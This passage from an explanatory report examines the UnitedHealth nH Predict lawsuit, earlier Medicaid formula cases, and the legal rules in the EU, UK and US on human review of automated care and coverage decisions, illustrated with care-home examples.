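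UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because Elkins considered them irrelevant to the contract claims. That makes sense in a case about who made the coverage decisions, but the lawsuit may never show whether the forecasts were accurate. She also left open for later in the case whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage.

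Hilton's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that the company received a 30-day extension to produce the documents after citing the volume and complexity of the records. The court granted another extension in May.

By August 2026, the plaintiffs were arguing that customers had overpaid, because they would not have paid as much for their insurance had they known that software would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth asked to add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which stops customers from claiming damages on the ground that a regulator-approved price should have been lower. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs reply that the company had known about the overpayment argument since 2023 and raised its defence too late.

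At that point, no witness had given a deposition (sworn testimony taken before trial). The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could represent other customers in a class action, and the trial was more than eighteen months away.

### The "90% error rate"

In their complaint, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth knows its nH Predict model has a 90% error rate, a figure that social media posts often repeat. They base it on their belief that more than 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal.

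Those two percentages can't produce an error rate. For 1,000 denials:

appeals = 1,000 × 0.002 = 2

reversals = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

The other 998 denials never went to appeal. With a reversal rate of 90%, the share of the 1,000 denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2%, if all 998 were correct, to nearly 100%, if all 998 were wrong.

As with the Australian funding reviews, the people who appeal are unlikely to be a random sample. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the insurer thinks it was wrong. KFF, a health policy research organisation, points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse its decision rather than let an appeal reach an independent reviewer, because losing there would hurt its plan's public quality rating.

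The 0.2% figure comes from a study of a different kind of insurance, plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces. Potter reports that in 2023, Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of denied authorization requests and won more than 80% of those appeals, so nearly one denial in ten was reversed. If each reversal corrected a real mistake, about 300,000 of that year's 3.2 million denials were wrong, even if every denial that nobody appealed was right. This is a better-supported criticism of insurers than the 90% figure, but it covers every company and every kind of care, including decisions made without an algorithm.

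nH Predict predicts a number of days, so an error rate for denials still wouldn't measure the error in its predictions. To measure how often its use harmed patients, researchers would need the same kind of blind check as for Australia's algorithm. Independent clinicians would take a random sample of everyone who received a forecast and judge how long each patient needed skilled care. The researchers could then count how often coverage ended too early. To tell whether reviewers made more mistakes with the software than without it, they would need to compare the result with similar cases from before July 2019.

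Comparing the forecast with the actual length of stay could be badly misleading, although it would be much easier. Suppose the program predicts 17 days, the insurer stops paying on day 17 and the patient goes home because she can't afford to stay. The forecast will look perfect, and if developers later add her stay to the database, it will also help train the program to predict 17 days for patients like her.

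### Denials before and after 2019

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, provides evidence from outside the lawsuit. It examines the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. According to RISE's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization investigation*, these companies covered nearly 60% of people in such plans, and the staff drew on more than 280,000 pages of their documents. The American Hospital Association (2024) reports that from 2019 to 2022 all three denied requests for post-acute care at far higher rates than requests for other care.

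UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, according to Senate figures quoted in *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). The rate rose each year while the company was introducing automated processes, according to the Senate subcommittee (Axios, 2024).

The software is a plausible explanation for such a large increase. But UnitedHealthcare brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures along with nH Predict in July 2019, so the before-and-after figures can't separate the software's effect from that of a contractor whose job was to manage the use of care. The pandemic also disrupted hospitals and nursing facilities during those years. Some of the additional denials may have been justified, since the denial rate doesn't show whether patients needed the care they requested.

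The Senate inquiry was about prior authorization, but most patients named in the lawsuit lost coverage partway through a stay. The plaintiffs' lawyers list ten stays that UnitedHealth allegedly stopped covering within about 19 days. UnitedHealth says its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse prior authorization, and that coordinators have not used it in those reviews since May 2023. The Senate figures are therefore good evidence that the company became much more restrictive, but weaker evidence of how nH Predict affected patients already in a facility.

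### Arkansas and Idaho

Courts ruled against state governments in two older cases about formulas used in Medicaid, the public insurance program for Americans with low incomes or disabilities. These formulas were much simpler than today's AI models.

In Arkansas, nurses used to assess disabled people at home and set their weekly hours of help using their own judgement. From 2016, nurses still asked the questions, but an algorithm used the answers to put each person into a group with a fixed number of hours, and the nurses could no longer change the result. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and use the toilet, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

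Bradley Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, and other recipients sued the state. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the formula on them. In 2018, a trial judge struck down the rule that had introduced it. The state lost because it had not given the public the notice its rulemaking law required, so the courts did not have to decide whether 32 hours was enough for anyone. The litigation also exposed a coding mistake that had affected people with cerebral palsy, mostly by reducing their hours. Nurses had no power to correct such results, even when they saw that the results made no sense.

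Idaho used a formula to set annual budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, based on the needs an assessor recorded for each person. When many budgets fell in 2011, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ruled in 2016 that Idaho had violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires a state to use fair procedures before it takes away a benefit someone is entitled to. He found the state's budget formula so unreliable that it cut people's budgets arbitrarily. Its developers had discarded most of their sample because of problems in the records, and the state had not properly checked the results. People also received too little explanation to challenge their budgets effectively. This ruling went further than the one in Arkansas, because better public notice would not have made Idaho's formula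 reliable.

Arkansas and Idaho had each put the limit on care into an official rule or formula, so the people affected had something specific to challenge. Lawyers could check whether Arkansas had announced its rule properly, and experts could test Idaho's calculations. An insurer's performance target is harder to challenge because the company can set it without public notice. The patient sees only a letter ending coverage, with no sign that the coordinator wanted to approve another week. The plaintiffs in Minnesota litigated for more than two years before a judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce the staff records that might show whether its target existed.

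## What the law asks of a human reviewer

UnitedHealth's defence is that its medical directors, who are doctors, make every denial, whatever nH Predict forecasts. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States also rely on a human reviewer to make automated advice safe, but they differ on what the reviewer needs. Some rules require a professional qualification, others require a power to override, and British law requires "meaningful" involvement. None of the rules described here sets a minimum time for a review, and most give someone like Mrs Pryce very little part in the review.

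### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Most duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. One group, listed in Annex III, includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits and services such as health care. Another group, under Annex I, is AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices. A program that drafts care plans for a private care home might belong to neither group. The Act also excludes software that only follows rules people have written, so it might not cover a simple points table, even one that determines how much care someone gets.

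The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively during use. Reviewers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. A ban on overrides like the one in Australia's home-care program would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

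The Act also names automation bias, and it requires developers to enable reviewers "to remain aware" of this possible tendency to rely too much on the output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, treats this requirement as new and hard to enforce.

 

It is also unclear how much awareness would help, since general warnings about error have had mixed results in experiments.

According to the same analysis, the Act concentrates on developers and neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a developer can put a warning on the screen, but the care home decides how many plans a nurse must review before giving the evening medicines.

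The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough time, but the article also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources, so a care home could argue that staffing is its own decision. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face.

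Lawmakers meant human oversight to deal with what other precautions miss. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists those precautions, which include risk management, data governance and accuracy standards. If these precautions work, the remaining mistakes will be rare, and people are worst at catching rare mistakes.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Even then, developers can keep selling a model that was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, as long as they don't significantly change its design.

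Organisations do have one duty towards staff in December 2026, which is to take measures to support their understanding of AI. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The same regulation weakened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure that staff understood AI well enough.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers points tables as well as AI. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

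An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by saying its software only advises. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and explained roughly how it calculated scores, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

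The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score like this, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the agency could refuse to explain the score on the grounds that it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it had not seen the calculation.

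The same reasoning could apply to care. Suppose a company in an EU country scores people's need for home care, and an insurer refuses extra hours to nearly everyone who scores below 60. The company may then have made a decision about each of those people and, if so, would owe them meaningful information about the logic behind it.

However, the court did not say how often a bank must follow scores before it "draws strongly" on them. Agreement statistics would not distinguish an insurer that agrees with 97% of scores after examining each case from one that never examines any. A separate company also produced the score in this case, so it is less certain how the reasoning applies to a nurse who approves the output of her own care home's software.

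Under Article 22, when a contract or consent permits an automated decision, the affected person can obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the result. A national law that authorises such decisions must offer at least the same rights. Decisions based on health data also require her explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition that holds even if the person doesn't invoke it. This matters for people with advanced dementia, who are unlikely to invoke their data rights.

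But these protections apply only when no human has taken a real part in the decision. If a nurse carefully reviews a resident's falls score before restricting her walks, Article 22 gives the resident no right to be heard, although she would have had one if the decision had been fully automated. The assumption seems to be that a human reviewer will listen to her, but the article doesn't require the nurse to ask for her views.

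A proposal to weaken Article 22 was part of a wider revision of EU digital law. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, the proposal was no longer in a draft that member states discussed in 2026.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Britain's version of Article 22. Its provisions on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Under them, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person. The Act doesn't otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can do so by regulation.

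Under the Act's separate rule for the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it. A nurse who clicks "approve" without reading has had that opportunity. Parliament chose different words for everyone else, so "meaningful" involvement presumably requires her to use that opportunity.

The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view. It published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and plans a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's summary, *New ICO guidance on ADM*, the draft says a person's involvement must be active and more than token.

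In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the new British approach as "allow-with-safeguards", which replaces a ban with exceptions. Much of the ban still applies in care because it covers decisions that use health data. If the nurse's approval of Mrs Pryce's falls score isn't meaningful, the home needs either her explicit consent, which she may lack the capacity to give, or a contractual or legal basis combined with a substantial public interest.

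A person subject to a significant automated decision must receive information about it and be able to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. As in the EU, these rights apply only if the decision was solely automated, so an organisation that overestimates its reviewers' part in the decision will wrongly conclude that they do not apply.

Employers seem to make that mistake. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions to recruit staff. Many had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. These findings can't show how common the mistake is in care, but care homes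 have much the same reason to believe that a signature at the end makes the decision human.

### American rules on refusing care

Two American rules are more specific about who must review a decision. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and her clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The insurer must give the patient a written explanation, and she can appeal.

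The agency that runs Medicare clarified in February 2024 that an insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need nursing care, but can't end coverage based on that prediction alone. It is therefore lawful to use a forecast like nH Predict's as a guide, and UnitedHealth says this is how it uses the tool.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes a little further for the state's own health plans and insurers. Only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not AI, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must consider the individual's clinical history and may not base its conclusion solely on group data. But federal law largely overrides state law on Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped Gene Lokken.

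Both rules specify what the reviewer must know about and what licence they must hold, but neither addresses the pressure alleged in Minnesota. A qualified doctor could read the right records, reach an independent view and still worry about a length-of-stay target.

They also concentrate on refusals, which makes sense for insurance because a wrong approval mostly costs money, while a wrong refusal can leave a patient without care. In a care home, the harm may come from an approval. When a nurse approves the recommendation that Mrs Pryce stop walking alone, no one has formally refused her anything, so a rule that required a human reviewer only for refusals would not protect her.

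### Whether oversight rules excuse bad tools

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks lawmakers are wrong to rely on human oversight. In 2022, he examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee government algorithms. He objected that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they don't reliably recognise bad advice or correct it. He also argued that the policies make flawed tools look acceptable, so an agency can buy a doubtful algorithm, assign an employee to oversee it and blame the employee when something goes wrong.

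Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

Much of the experimental evidence supports his first objection. Nurses in the Ohio State experiment misjudged patients they would have assessed well on their own, and most remedies changed how often people followed the software without making them much more selective about when to follow it.

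The best reply comes from a child-welfare hotline in the United States, where a technical fault made a tool show some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. The staff had information about the families besides the score, just as people who work with Mrs Pryce every day have other information about her. Participants in most experiments, by contrast, had no information that the software lacked.

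A second reply is that Green's review would take place before anyone had met the resident. It could establish that a falls score is accurate enough to buy, but someone would still have to notice that Mrs Pryce's two falls happened during a chest infection. Green's proposal does allow human reviewers, but it reasonably requires evidence that they can do the job.

His second objection is harder to answer. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". A supplier can blame the nurse who signed, who can in turn blame the score. SCHUFA similarly said that its partners made the decisions. The CJEU responded by giving the maker of the score its own duties, which seems better than holding the last person in the chain responsible for everything.

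### Forty care plans in an hour

Sterz, Baum and colleagues proposed in 2024 that, to be effective, a reviewer must know enough about the situation, have the power to change the outcome, be able to act on her own judgement, and have intentions that suit the role. Meeting these conditions takes time, which care homes rarely have to spare.

If software at Mrs Pryce's home proposes changes to 40 care plans and a registered nurse has an hour to review them, she has 90 seconds for each plan.

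The reviewer starts with too little knowledge. At 240 words a minute, she would need two and a half minutes to read a 600-word plan, so she can't finish even one in the time allowed. Mrs Pryce's plan recommends supervised walks because of "two falls in March", but the care worker who knows about the infection is busy helping someone in the bath.

The nurse has the power to reject a change, but the program requires a written justification, which takes her six minutes. If she rejects five changes, she spends half an hour on the forms and has only 51 seconds for each of the other 35 plans, so each rejection makes the rest of her review worse. She also cannot provide an extra member of staff to walk with Mrs Pryce.

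The nurse may have excellent motives and still approve recommendations she should reject. She wants residents to be safe, and she knows that her manager will ask about a fall after she rejects a recommendation, but not about a walk a resident never took. By the 38th plan she is tired and has approved the previous 12. Choosing a more caring nurse wouldn't fix this. The home would have to make disagreeing with a recommendation no harder or riskier for her than agreeing with it.

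A proper check might mean 15 minutes with each resident and someone who knows them. For 40 residents that is ten hours, which no home could manage every week. The home could instead sort the changes into routine ones and ones that restrict a resident. If 30 changes are routine and take 20 seconds each, the nurse has 50 minutes left for the other ten, or five minutes each. That is enough time to find the care worker but probably not to watch anyone walk, so the home might hold those ten over for its Thursday meeting. Someone would also have to check the sorting, since a program could class "softer diet" as routine even though it would mean Mr Hale could no longer have toast.

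In this example, the developer could satisfy much of Article 14 with a clear override button, good instructions and a warning about automation bias. Whether the home satisfied Article 26 would depend on whether "necessary support" includes time. The British test looks more promising, though a regulator would first have to see the software's log. The log would show 40 approvals at about 90 seconds each, so the regulator could reasonably conclude that her involvement was not meaningful.

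### Reviewers who will not look

Having plenty of time does not help if an organisation refuses to reconsider its decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 report concerns a visa, but an organisation could also refuse to reconsider a funding level.

A man the report calls Mr D was living in Australia with his family while he sought a protection visa. One division of a tribunal sent his case back to the Department of Home Affairs for reconsideration. Another division then ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the case, because the first had already dealt with it. The department's records included the second ruling but left out the reason for it. The department's system treated Mr D as if he had never made a valid application for review, and in October 2023 it automatically cancelled the temporary visa that let him work.

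Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Staff told him to apply for a new visa, then turned down two applications, the second because nobody had revoked the cancellation. When he complained, the department replied that it could not review a decision once made and that he should stop complaining about the matter. His employer had suspended him, and his family had no income for more than two months before a third application succeeded.

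The Ombudsman found that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. The department already had all the information it needed to discover the mistake. People handled Mr D's case several times, but they treated the computer's output as a fact about him. The Ombudsman recommended that the department apologise and review its safeguards, and urged all agencies to be willing to consider that an automated output could be wrong. The department accepted all six recommendations.

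One case can't show how common this is, but it shows why a right to "human intervention" needs to include a duty to look at the evidence again. If Mrs Pryce's daughter sends the home a video of her mother walking steadily to the garden, the home doesn't address that evidence by replying that the score is high.

### What the person receiving care can ask for

| Rule | Who must review | Reviewer's power | What the affected person is owed | In force in December 2026? |
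|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Someone with competence, training, authority and support | Disregard, override or reverse the output | Notice that a high-risk system is in use, for Annex III systems | No; from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone acting for the organisation, after a permitted automated decision | Intervene in the decision | A chance to give her view and contest the decision | Yes |
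| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Someone whose involvement is meaningful; otherwise the safeguards apply | Not specified in detail | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage rules | A doctor or other professional with relevant expertise, before a medical refusal | Approve or refuse coverage | Written reasons and an appeal | Yes |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed doctor or other competent licensed professional | Decide whether care is necessary | A decision based on her own clinical circumstances | Yes |

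Most of these rules protect the reviewer's role. The GDPR and the British law give the affected person the clearest say, but usually after the decision and only if no human was meaningfully involved. An American patient can appeal, but only after a refusal. None of the five rules requires anyone to ask Mrs Pryce about the garden before the nurse approves the plan.

In England, the Mental Capacity Act gives Mrs Pryce the stronger protection, although it isn't about software. However accurate the falls score is, staff must respect her choice or, if she lacks capacity, involve her as far as possible. A nurse who spends 90 seconds on the plan and never speaks to her risks breaching the Act, even if the review counts as meaningful under data protection law.

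A group based at the University of Oxford tried to start from the person receiving care when developing guidance on generative AI. From February 2024, more than 70 people and organisations took part, including people who use care, relatives, care workers, providers and technology companies. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *The responsible use of Generative AI in adult social care* describes people with experience of care as equal contributors. It defines responsible use as use that supports values such as independence, dignity, and choice and control, and does not "undermine, harm or unfairly breach" them.

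The guidance includes "I" statements, which people receiving care can use to check whether a technology is being used responsibly, and "we" statements, which providers and developers can compare with their own work. These give Mrs Pryce or her daughter a reason to raise the matter before anything has gone wrong. But a word like "unfairly" is open to dispute, and the guidance doesn't specify a reviewer or a penalty.

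The group knew that voluntary guidance was not enough, and called on British governments to put a body in charge of addressing the gaps in regulation. Katie Thorn, one of its leaders, reports serious concerns about using generative AI to write care plans or decide what people need. In her trade magazine contribution (*Into Perspective*), she also argues that those who buy and commission care should help to build in safeguards. A council that pays for places in Mrs Pryce's home could, for instance, make it a condition of the contract that nobody restricts a resident based on a score without first talking to the resident.
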